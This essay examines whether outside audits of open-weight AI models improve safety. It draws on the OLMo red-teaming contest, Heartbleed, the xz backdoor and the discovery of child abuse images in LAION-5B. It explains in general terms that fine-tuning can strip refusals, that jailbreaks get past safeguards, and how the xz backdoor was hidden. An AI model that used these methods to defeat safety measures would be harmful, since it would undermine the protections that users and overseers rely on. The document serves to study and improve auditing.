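# Independent auditing of open AI models: whether it improves safety, and what resources and incentives it needs

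## What it means to audit an open model, and why it might help

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is essentially a large file of numbers called weights, which determine how it behaves. Its developer produces the weights by training the model on data. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let outsiders use the model only through a website or a paid service. Others publish the file, so anyone with enough computing power can run, study or change the model without asking. An independent audit is a structured examination of a model, or of claims about it, by people who do not work for its developer. Published weights make such audits easier to carry out. It is less clear that the audits make AI safer, because a flaw that an auditor has described keeps causing harm until someone repairs it and the people running the model switch to the repaired version.

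### Audits, company tests and casual use

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, treat an AI audit as a structured evaluation of how far a model, and the process that produced it, meet a set of requirements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use a more demanding definition, in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation so that others can rely on the result. This work may include both evaluation (measuring a property of a system) and verification (checking whether a specific claim is true, such as the reported amount of computing power used in training). They write with the leading closed developers in mind, and note that only part of their scheme applies to open-weight models, which auditors can often examine without negotiating for access.

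Developers test their own models and know them better than any outsider does, but the testers work for a company that wants to ship a product. Brundage and colleagues describe groupthink and pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Testing by developers of open models is also often limited. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four evaluation approaches they thought suited to the risks of published weights. One family met all four, and most met none. The reviewers proposed these approaches themselves, so few developers can have been following them.

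A single bad answer from a chatbot is hard to interpret. Every model fails at some rate, so the answer may be an instance of a known weakness or the first sign of a general one. This distinction caused trouble at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 people tried to find flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, report that the judges sent back most of the 200 submissions at the first stage of review, most commonly because the entrant had only demonstrated a known kind of failure. The judges wanted an argument, with evidence, that the model systematically fell short of what its documentation promised. One security engineer began with single trick prompts, was frustrated by the rejections, learned to build systematic demonstrations and finished with $2,350 in prizes. The move from single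 prompts to systematic demonstrations is roughly the step from casual use to auditing. Auditing also depends on the developer stating what the model is for, because otherwise nobody can show that it falls short.

### What a release gives the auditor

Models described as "open" differ in how much their developers release. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not its training data or training code. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and documentation. Developers often call both open-weight and fully open models "open source", whatever the licence. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that Meta called Llama 2 open source while its licence barred commercial use by firms with more than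 700 million monthly users. They set licences aside in their analysis, reasoning that the terms will not deter anyone planning serious harm.

What an auditor can learn depends on their access to the model, and Casper and colleagues supply the standard terms for describing it. Black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs. White-box access means inspecting and changing the weights and the internal activity they produce. Grey-box access lies between the two. For example, the auditor might see the probabilities the model gives to its possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and used the model, including training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results.

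One of their examples shows the difference. Suppose an auditor suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can ask the same questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers. If the answers match, the auditor has learned about those questions but can only guess about others. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal activity during the conversation. If a classifier (a small program that sorts data into categories) cannot predict from that activity which politics the user has revealed, the auditor has much better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander, because the model seems not to represent the user's politics at all. Neither test shows where a bias came from. For that, the auditor needs outside-the-box information, such as who supplied the human judgements in the training data and whether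 that group was representative.

White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected data. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of new examples almost entirely undid the refusals. Anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights can do the same, so an auditor who wants to know what the model will do for a malicious user has to fine-tune it too, rather than only question the released version.

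So an open-weight release gives everyone permanent white-box access, but outside-the-box access only to what the developer chooses to document. Someone who downloads such a model may know less about its training than an auditor invited in by a closed developer. But according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of the leading systems had only black-box access as of December 2025. Casper and colleagues base their case for deeper access mainly on what each auditing technique requires. A later experiment, AuditBench, tested whether white-box access helps auditors in practice.

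### The argument for openness

A company can hire only so many testers, but academics, rival firms, government bodies and hobbyists can all examine a public model, and together they have expertise that no single developer can assemble. The precedent is outside review of open-source software, which has a mixed record.

Some of what those people do requires a model's weights. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read 258 papers whose methods needed weights and 137 that used closed models. They sorted the work into eight uses, five of which were possible only with weights. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly needed them too, because closed developers offer only limited versions of either. Prompting did not, and it was nearly all that researchers did with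 closed models. The 258 papers were chosen because their methods needed weights, so the counts cannot show how common such work is, and most research of this kind is not auditing. Still, an auditor confined to closed models would have far fewer tools.

An outside evaluator of a closed model depends on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and the company can influence the timing and scope of the evaluation and what the evaluator may publish. Evaluators who have downloaded an open model's weights don't depend on the developer in these ways.

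Open models also let researchers repeat each other's tests, because a downloaded copy doesn't change. Miller and colleagues note that when closed developers retire old versions of their models, no one can replicate findings about them. Full openness lets outsiders study training too. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes outside researchers who used Olmo 3's training data, and copies of the model saved partway through training, to show that paraphrased test questions in the data can inflate a model's apparent progress. Ai2 is defending its own policy there, but weights alone would not have been enough for that study. *Public Safety*, from the report on open weights by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, similarly says that weights are necessary for most useful testing but not sufficient for more exhaustive testing.

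### Bugs, deeper problems and the alternatives

Seger and colleagues accept a good part of this, but their reply depends on the kind of fault an outsider is likely to find. Outsiders can help to spot discrete bugs, such as interface glitches, exposed data or faulty log-ins, but the developer can then fix these in-house at low cost. A reporting system or a cash reward can also attract many outsiders without any release of weights. They concede that this is an imperfect substitute, because people who lack the full materials will miss things, and users of a closed model cannot write a patch themselves and submit it.

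Openness helps more with complex safety problems than with bugs. Complex problems are harder to find because large models acquire abilities that nobody designed, and some of these come to light only months after release, when a user tries the right prompt or connects the model to other software. Since nobody knows in advance what to look for, it is more useful to have many examiners with varied approaches. Some behaviour also appears only after fine-tuning, which a closed developer's service may restrict. However, the same access lets malicious users search for dangerous behaviour, which complicates the argument for both supporters and critics of open models.

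Seger and colleagues also doubt that outsiders can use all the access they would get. Safety researchers outside the big companies sometimes lack the hardware to run the largest models, and in 2023 Seger and colleagues judged interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, too immature to benefit much from access to those models. They also warn that a developer cannot withdraw published weights and that users can remove the safeguards. Deleting a single line of code was enough to remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They conclude that developers should not openly release some highly capable models, at least initially. They were writing about models they expected in the near future, and thought that openness had done more good than harm so far.

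They would replace it with a set of partial substitutes. A developer can release successively larger versions through a controlled service and watch how people use each one. It can give vetted auditors a restricted download, or offer a research service that allows freer fine-tuning than ordinary customers get. It can also draw on a standing community of red-teamers, who attack a system to expose its weaknesses, and pay bounties to members of the public. Casper and colleagues add on-site inspection, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. All of these substitutes have drawbacks. Restricted downloads can leak. Meta gave the first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, and a week later the weights were on the public internet. A developer that chooses its own auditors can choose friendly ones, so Seger and colleagues want independent selection, reports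 that go to the public or to a government overseer, and perhaps compulsory audits for the most dangerous models.

Bounties had an early trial. From 30 November to 31 December 2022 OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on problematic outputs from ChatGPT. Seger and colleagues report more than 1,500 submissions, $20,000 in prizes and few discoveries beyond what OpenAI's own red-teamers had already noticed. (The prize figure looks too high. The rules in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) allowed for at most twenty prizes of $500 each, in credit for OpenAI's services, which makes $10,000.)

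This is weak evidence against bounties in general. Entrants could use only the chat window. Three OpenAI employees judged the entries, and a third of the score was for ideas on collecting feedback from more people, which has little to do with finding flaws. A researcher cited in a 2023 report on safety bounties by the research organisation Rethink Priorities blamed the poor results mainly on the contest's design, and would next time ask each entrant for a set of examples of one specific problem.

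The OLMo contest came close to that. It asked for systematic evidence and paid out $7,400 from a $10,000 pool. Even so, McGregor and colleagues found that every report needed something like a small peer review. More examiners produce more reports, so someone has to fund more reviewing. When the judges introduced $50 prizes for striking single prompts, they received so many jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) that they had to stop paying for single prompts after the first day. Although OLMo's weights were public, most of the reports the judges accepted came through the event's chat interface.

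### Whom publication helps

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, generalized the worry about malicious users after a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the model's full weights and called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers will find things out regardless, so it is better to publish and let defenders prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when this reasoning holds and identified five factors.

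The effect of publishing a flaw depends partly on counterfactual possession, meaning who would have had the knowledge anyway. Publication gives little to attackers who would soon have discovered the flaw themselves, or to defenders who already knew about it. The effect also depends on people's capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge, since a result is useless to those who cannot understand it or lack what else they need to act on it. Publication therefore most affects people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to have produced it. Published weights bring many more people into this group because they spare users the expense of training a model.

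The other three factors affect only defenders. The first is how many more people will work on a defence once the knowledge is public. The second is whether a solution is available, since a superficial change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be fundamental to the system. The third is how much effort or money it takes to get a solution to everyone who needs it.

Software flaws score well on this list because attackers can often find them unaided, a programmer can usually write a complete patch within weeks, and automatic updates carry it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 publication on master-key locks, which showed how to work out the key to every door in a building from the key to one of them. The only fully effective remedy was to replace the system in each building. Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that AI is often more like the locks, because its misuse tends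 to exploit social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. Seger and colleagues add that developers often cannot locate the source of a failure inside a model, and that their fixes tend to be partial.

Shevlane and Dafoe call their conclusion tentative, and they left out the other benefits of open science. They were also writing about research that people might misuse. With an open model, their questions apply both to releasing the weights and to publishing what auditors find in them, and the answers can differ. Once the weights are out, attackers can search them too, so keeping a finding secret delays them less than it would with a closed model. Weaknesses that researchers found in open models have also applied to closed ones, so publishing them both warns the developers of closed models and helps those who would attack them.

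### From access to adoption

For an audit to make the users of a model safer, five things have to happen in order: access, search, report, fix and adoption.

Auditors must be able to run a model as well as download it. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates the release of a model from the practical means of using it, which include computing resources and technical usability. Smaller models need only modest hardware. Most of those surveyed by Miller and colleagues had between 7 and 70 billion weights and could run on one graphics processor or a small cluster, and Seger and colleagues put the hardware for the largest Llama 2 model at about $4 an hour. Larger models cost more. Someone with the skill must also spend time looking for problems, which publication permits but does not require. They then have to report what they find to a person who can act on it, with enough evidence to persuade that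 person. Finally, a fix has to be possible, and the developer has to make it.

Users adopt a fix when they replace the flawed version with the corrected one. A closed developer can change the model on its own servers, which gives every user the new version at once. The developer of an open model can only publish a new file and rely on users to switch to it. Seger and colleagues note that downstream developers fail to install patches more often than not even with ordinary open-source software, where a patch usually makes the product better. A safety update to a model often removes behaviour that some users valued, so those users, and especially malicious ones, have a reason to keep the old file.

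An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose that a published model has a dangerous flaw. The chance that somebody finds and reports it is 0.6. If they do, the chance that the developer fixes it is 0.5, and if the developer does, the chance that a given user moves to the fixed version is 0.3. The chance that this user ends up with a corrected model is then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09,

or 9 in 100. Perfect searching would raise that only to 0.15, while doubling the rate of adoption would raise it to 0.18. Suppose also that auditors publish everything they find. On the same numbers, the chance that the user is running a model with a publicly known flaw is 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.51.

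The product leaves out some benefits an audit can have. An unfavorable report may persuade a hospital not to install the model. NTIA points out that a developer can use auditors' findings in its next model, and that other developers can avoid the same weakness in theirs. These benefits don't depend on anyone updating their copy of the model, but they don't help people who keep running the flawed one.

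## OpenSSL and xz Utils: what outside review of public code achieved

The usual argument for letting outsiders review software comes from Eric Raymond, a programmer who had watched volunteers build the Linux operating system. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if a project has enough testers and co-developers, someone will soon be able to describe almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. The claim covers searching, reporting and fixing, but not whether users install the fix. It also assumes that people who can look do look. OpenSSL and xz Utils, two pieces of public code on which much of the internet depends, have since tested that assumption.

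### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library (code that other programs reuse) for encrypting internet traffic. Two computers with an encrypted connection can exchange "heartbeats", short messages that confirm the other machine is still there. The sender states how long its message is, and the receiver sends the same text back. In December 2011 a developer added this feature to OpenSSL without checking that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent thousands, and receive the letters followed by whatever was stored next to them in the server's memory.

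Each request yielded up to 64 kilobytes, and an attacker could repeat it indefinitely. The Finnish security company Codenomicon tried this on its own servers and reports in *The Heartbleed Bug* that it obtained passwords, emails and the servers' secret keys without leaving a trace in the logs. With a secret key, an attacker can impersonate a website and decrypt traffic recorded earlier. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that 24 to 55% of popular encrypted sites were exposed.

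The flawed version came out in March 2012 and the corrected one on 7 April 2014, so anyone could have read the faulty code for just over two years. OpenSSL's own reviewers had passed it. Neel Mehta of Google's security team and a group of three Codenomicon engineers found the flaw independently. All four were security professionals, and the Codenomicon group found it while improving a commercial testing product. That product tests running systems, so it could probably have exposed the same flaw in closed software.

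OpenSSL had very little capacity to look for such things itself. Its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations, enough by an acmqueue article's estimate to buy roughly 20 hours of a good programmer's time, for more than half a million lines of code. Most of its other income came from contracts for work that particular customers wanted, which seldom included reviewing old code. Walden counts two main developers, neither full-time, although one member of the team had no other job and lived on the contract work. Nearly 1,500 reported issues were open when the Heartbleed news broke.

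### What the money bought

Within months, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon agreed to give $300,000 each over three years, or $2.1 million in total, according to LXer, a Linux news site. The Linux Foundation set up a fund for critical software, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit. Donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the OpenSSL project had fifteen members.

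Walden measured the effect by comparing the project's activity before and after April 2014. Changes per month rose from about 46 to about 169. Before Heartbleed, people reported four vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) in a typical year. From 2014 to 2016 they reported 91, of which 86 were in code that was already public before Heartbleed. From 2017 to 2019 the rate fell to about seven a year, and the flaws were less severe on average.

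This is good evidence that OpenSSL had lacked people looking for vulnerabilities, rather than access to the code. It is weaker evidence for any particular way of spending money, because funding, publicity and new working practices all arrived at the same time. The commissioned audit seems to have contributed little directly, since only one vulnerability report credits its team. All sixteen reports that name a discovery technique name fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input until something breaks. Most reports name no technique, so fuzzing's true share is unknown. Walden concludes more generally that a low count of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody is trying to find them. The same could be true of an AI model with no known flaws.

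Getting the fix to users was harder than writing it. Within 48 hours, the hundred most popular websites had patched, but 11% of encrypted sites among the top million were still vulnerable. Site owners also had to replace their secret keys, which attackers might already hold, and revoke the certificates issued for the old ones, but most did not. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) examined vulnerable certificates of a type that requires stricter identity checks, whose owners should have been more careful than most. Weeks after the announcement, owners had not reissued 67% of them and had not revoked 88%.

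In a talk at the congress of the CCC (2014), a German hackers' association, researchers who had scanned the internet for vulnerable machines reported that notifying the operators raised the patching rate by nearly 50%. They had expected mass notification to be too difficult or to have little effect.

### The xz backdoor

The developer who caused Heartbleed made an honest mistake. In 2024 someone put a flaw into public code on purpose.

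xz Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. From late 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan sent him useful contributions. In 2022 several other accounts, which many observers suspect belonged to the same operation, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in another maintainer. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. He gradually gave Jia Tan more control, and by 2023 the account was publishing releases. Nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

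In late February 2024 a new release of xz contained a backdoor, hidden code that threatened SSH, the standard way to log in to a Linux server remotely. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains how the attacker hid it. Most of the malicious code sat in two compressed files disguised as test data. Patrakov (2024), writing on a security mailing list, named the files, and one of the names marks its file as deliberately corrupt. Compression tools are tested on corrupt files, so this one would not have looked odd. Another part was only in the release archives, the packaged copies that Linux distributors download. A reviewer who read the public repository, where the project keeps its working code, would have seen nothing wrong.

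Andres Freund, who found the backdoor, was a database developer, not a security analyst, as Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* points out. Over several weeks he noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian Linux used too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool gave errors. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) says he first suspected Debian's copy of xz, then realised that the project's own releases were compromised. He published his analysis on 29 March, about five weeks after the first bad release. He judged that the person who made the changes was probably directly involved, because they had discussed supposed "fixes" on several mailing lists (quoted in Delalande, 2024).

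Once Freund was suspicious, public code let him follow the delay from the login program into the compression library, open the release archive and compare it with the repository. A user of closed software could have done little more than report the slow login to the supplier. But Freund wasn't reviewing xz when he noticed the problem, and if the malicious code had run a little faster he might never have looked. Openness had also helped the attacker, since maintainers who accept contributions from strangers have to decide which of them to trust.

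According to Linux Compatible, most of the affected Linux distributions were very new or continuously updated, so people on older systems that were updated less often escaped. Heartbleed had likewise spared those still running OpenSSL's older branches, which means prompt updating protects users only if somebody has checked the update.

### Do more reviewers mean fewer flaws?

Both cases are famous because ordinary review failed, so they can't show how often it works. Several researchers have looked for a general pattern.

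*An empirical investigation of socio-technical code review metrics and security vulnerabilities* (Meneely, Neuberger and colleagues, 2014) studied Chromium, the public code behind Google's Chrome browser. The researchers linked 159,254 code reviews to 667 vulnerabilities that had survived review and reached users. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to contain a vulnerability, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to contain one if their reviewers had previously worked on reviews of security fixes.

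It would be a mistake to conclude that reviewers cause vulnerabilities. Developers may well ask more people to look at code they already find difficult, and file size is a poor measure of difficulty. Another possible explanation is that each reviewer relaxes when others are also looking. The finding about experience is easier to interpret, and some arithmetic shows why it could matter so much. If each of *n* reviewers independently has a chance *p* of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one of them does is

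1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Twenty casual readers with a 1% chance each of finding a flaw would find it about 18% of the time, slightly less often than two specialists with a 10% chance each, who would find it 19% of the time. If the casual readers also leave the work to one another, each reader's chance falls as the group grows, and the group does even worse.

*Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) tested whether code review was linked to fewer security bugs in 2,881 projects on GitHub, the largest site for hosting public code. It measured coverage (whether anyone besides the author had looked at a change) separately from participation (how many people commented). After adjusting for project size, age, popularity and other factors, ten more unreviewed changes were associated with 1.70% more security bugs, but the typical number of commenters made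 no detectable difference. A first reviewer therefore seems to help a little, and additional reviewers may have no measurable effect.

The effect is small and the measurement is rough. The sample had 464,280 bug reports, too many to read, so Thompson trained a neural network to estimate what share of each project's reports concerned security. In tests, the estimates were off by about 4 percentage points on average, a large error given that only an estimated 4.5% of all reports concerned security. Thompson argues that such errors should be unrelated to a project's review habits. If so, they would make the pattern harder to detect but would not create a false one.

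Other researchers counted the people who change code, which is a looser test of Raymond's claim because writing code also creates flaws. Meneely (2011), in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, found that 44.4% of Linux kernel files changed by nine or more developers had a vulnerability, compared with 2.9% of other files. Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019), in *Linus's Law*, found that files with more developers had more flaws in seven Java projects, but found no such relationship in almost a hundred Python projects. They detected flaws with automated tools, which miss many kinds of problem.

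None of these studies assigned reviewers at random. Thompson describes an earlier experiment that tested skill more directly. Researchers hired 30 developers to inspect a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably better. This seems to conflict with the Chromium result, though general programming experience differs from experience of fixing security flaws. On balance, the evidence favours ensuring that someone competent looks at each change over maximising the number of people who could.

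### Cheap findings, expensive checking

By 2026 AI systems had removed much of the shortage of people searching for security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, described the change in a talk that October. For years curl had paid outsiders who reported flaws, believing that people needed a reason to spend time searching. Then chatbots let people write reports with almost no effort. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that someone still had to check, although it cited a function that did not exist, described a crash that did not happen and included an invented debugging session. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying bounties, and it also left HackerOne, the service through which it had received reports.

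Junk reports declined, but the total stayed high because, Stenberg says, good reports then arrived in large numbers, even with no money on offer. The change may be partly due to the end of the bounty, which had given people a reason to submit junk, and partly to better AI tools. The new reports are usually technically correct, but they often describe an ordinary bug as a security flaw, and several people running the same tools submit the same finding. Each report takes hours to days to assess, and a good one takes longer than an obvious fake. At one working day each, five reports a week would occupy a full-time maintainer. Fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, but reporters rarely supply the fix.

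Curl is unusually well run, so other projects may cope less well. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern. Lasse Collin was in roughly this position before the xz attack, and an exhausted maintainer has more reason to welcome help from a stranger.

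Companies can do some of the checking before a report reaches the maintainers. In a pilot by GitHub and its owner Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe the pilot in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, a title which suggests that even checked reports leave undone the more valuable half of the work, fixing the bugs.

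Maintainers also have less time to fix flaws. They traditionally keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an argument by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy that AI agents can now turn small public clues into working attacks, so secrecy protects projects for less time and they must release patches faster. A project's own fixes can supply the clues. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in the version people run. These missing fixes, which used to be very hard to find, are now easy to find.

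The industry has responded by forming coalitions to secure public code. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes these efforts. But *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning from computer scientists that AI coding tools are adding to maintainers' review work while many projects still lack reliable funding. OpenSSL got its staff only after a disaster, and a project that has not yet had one may still struggle to persuade funders to pay for staff.

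### Why models are harder to repair

Software reviewers can read the code they are reviewing. Once somebody had noticed Heartbleed, the OpenSSL team could find the faulty lines, understand the mistake and add the missing check. An AI model's weights can't be read this way, and are more like the two disguised test files in xz, which were public for weeks but which a reviewer could not understand by looking at them. Curl's precautions now include banning such files and making releases that outsiders can rebuild from the source code and compare with the published version. An open-weight model consists almost entirely of such a file, and nobody can rebuild it without the training data and code. Auditors must mostly start from odd behaviour, as Freund did, but they have much less chance of tracing it to a cause.

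Fixing a flaw in code is also less likely to disrupt other functions than fixing one in a model. OpenSSL users who could not install the new version could rebuild the old one with heartbeats switched off, and everything else worked as before. Training a model to refuse one kind of dangerous request changes weights that also affect its other behavior. The model may start refusing similar but harmless requests, or still comply when a user rewords the dangerous one.

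Heartbleed is close to a best case for the problem Shevlane and Dafoe raised of getting a solution to everyone who needs it. The patch was free and removed nothing users wanted, and server owners who didn't install it risked their own secrets. Many owners still did only part of the work. Users who dislike a model's safety update often have no such stake in installing it, because it protects strangers. Researchers could also find vulnerable OpenSSL servers by scanning the internet, and write to their owners. Nobody can scan for a model file on a private computer, so its developer may not know whom to warn.

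## LAION-5B: outside researchers find abuse images in an open dataset

Image generators learn from images paired with captions. In the early 2020s the largest collections of such pairs belonged to companies that kept them private, so a German non-profit called LAION built public ones. LAION-5B, which it released in 2022, covered 5.85 billion images. For each image, the dataset listed the web address, the caption and some automatic scores, such as how likely the image was to be pornographic. It did not include the images themselves, so anyone who wanted to train a model on it had to download them from the original sites.

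*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built the dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They took images with alt text, the short description that a website supplies for people who cannot see the picture. A program compared each image with its description and discarded poor matches, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. The rest were too many for anyone to look through. The team hoped that outsiders would audit and refine the dataset, and recommended it only for academic research. By then, developers had trained the open-weight image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of it, and Google had trained a version of its Imagen model partly on LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset.

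### The early warnings

LAION-400M came with a search page, and people who tried it soon complained that harmless queries returned pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, looked into this within weeks of the release and found 34,516 entries whose captions contained "Desi", a word for people of South Asian origin. About a third of these, 11,782 entries, had sexual terms in the caption or web address, but LAION's own filter had marked only 164 of them as unsafe. The list of sexual terms was crude (it included "hot" and "adult"), so some of the entries were probably innocent, but the filter must still have missed many unsafe ones. The auditors also warned that such datasets take in illegal material, including images of sexual abuse, which a model might memorise and reproduce.

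LAION acted on part of this. Schuhmann and colleagues say the audit prompted them to tag inappropriate content better in LAION-5B. However, users of the data still had to decide whether to exclude what was tagged, and the new dataset was about fourteen times as large as LAION-400M. LAION's leaders also knew that child abuse images might have slipped in, and they discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

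In a second audit, *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether LAION-5B was any cleaner than the smaller LAION-400M. An automatic classifier rated 0.298% of the sampled captions in LAION-400M as hateful, and 0.344% in the English part of LAION-5B. The auditors had the resources to check only 16 million entries. The English part alone took 6.2 terabytes to store, whereas LAION had estimated that it could collect another billion entries for $5,000. The 2021 auditors also reported nausea and headaches from the auditing, and worked away from their offices so that colleagues would not see the images.

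Neither audit established whether the data contained child sexual abuse material. According to David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, US law forbids researchers to search for such images and requires them to report any they come across.

### Searching without looking

The Observatory, a small university group that studied the abuse of online services, began investigating the dataset in September 2023. Another researcher had tipped it off after seeing suspicious captions in the dataset and being unable to get anyone to act. Three months later Thiel (2023) published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). He explained the method in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*.

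The study relied on hashes, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from an image. Child-protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of abuse images they have already identified, so software can recognise a known image without anyone having to see it. Some hashes match only an identical file, but the kind used by PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service, can also match altered copies.

Thiel selected entries that seemed most likely to be illegal and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, which fetched and checked the images so that none passed through Stanford's computers. The sample from the original tip produced no matches, but later samples did. Thiel sent each match to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may lawfully examine such images. The staff confirmed the match, rejected it or recorded that they could not tell. Thiel then used the confirmed cases to help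 choose more entries to check.

Hash lists cannot catch abuse images that nobody has reported before. To look for these, Thiel ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, in a temporary cloud system and sent the most likely matches to the Canadian Centre. He also compared fingerprints already stored in LAION's data with a list held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of abuse images. The Stanford Internet Observatory says in its summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, that its researchers viewed no abuse content and reported their matches to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre.

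### How many images there were

The study found 3,226 suspected abuse images. Outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them but could not check every match, so the other 2,218 may also include abuse images.

Thiel examined about 32 million entries, roughly half a percent of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). A full check was impractical because PhotoDNA accepted five queries a second by default, so 5.85 billion images would take about 37 years. Multiplying the result by 200 would not give a valid estimate of the total, because Thiel had picked the entries that looked most suspicious. But the count was almost certainly too low. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and some of those images may have been online when developers trained their models. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number might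 be two to five times what he found.

*Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes LAION's own later count. LAION compared fingerprints of the images in LAION-5B with those Thiel supplied and more than 16 million from child-protection organisations. It found 2,236 matching links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls this an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. It isn't a true upper bound, though, because LAION used hashes that match only identical files. These would have missed resized copies of known images, as well as any image missing from the lists. LAION found only 1,714 matches for the 3,114 fingerprints Thiel supplied.

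The images' effect on the models is also unclear. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, they probably had some influence but not necessarily a drastic one, because a model that has learned about children and sexual activity separately can combine the two. If so, deleting every illegal image before training would have kept images of the victims' abuse from being copied again, but would not by itself have stopped the models from producing new abuse images. To prevent that, developers would also have had to exclude lawful pornography or pictures of children.

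### Cleaning the dataset

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its study. It complains that it learned of the study from Bloomberg journalists only a day ahead, although the Observatory had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint seems fair, because software security researchers customarily first tell the people who can fix a flaw. LAION took the data offline within a day, so earlier notice might have removed the links from circulation weeks sooner.

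Repairing the dataset took another eight months. Thiel had at first expected simply to delete the bad links, but then realized that anyone who compared the old and new versions could identify the deleted links and use them as a directory of abuse images. To hide those links, LAION removed about 65 million entries in all, most of which its filters had only flagged as suspicious. The 2,236 matched links were about one in 29,000 of the deletions. LAION worked from fingerprints, so its staff never had to open a link.

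LAION released the resulting dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, with about 5.5 billion entries. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported for exposing private information about children, and began asking people who download the data for their affiliation.

Thiel thinks LAION could have kept out every known abuse image when it first built the dataset by consulting a child-protection organisation. LAION instead relied on its own software and a list of keywords, some of which made little sense. It now advises other dataset builders to consult such organisations.

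### What nobody could recall

LAION could replace the file on its own site, but other people still had copies of the old dataset and of the pictures they had downloaded with it. It urged these holders to switch to the new version, or to compare the two and delete anything that was not in the new one. LAION cannot make them do so or find out how many did. The holders' legal position was also uncertain. Thiel pointed out that the relevant laws were written for people who collect abuse images deliberately, not for a laboratory with a thousand of them among billions of files.

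The Observatory's reports to the child-protection bodies did some good whether or not anyone updated a dataset, because those bodies can ask websites to take the original images down. The Observatory said at publication that this had begun.

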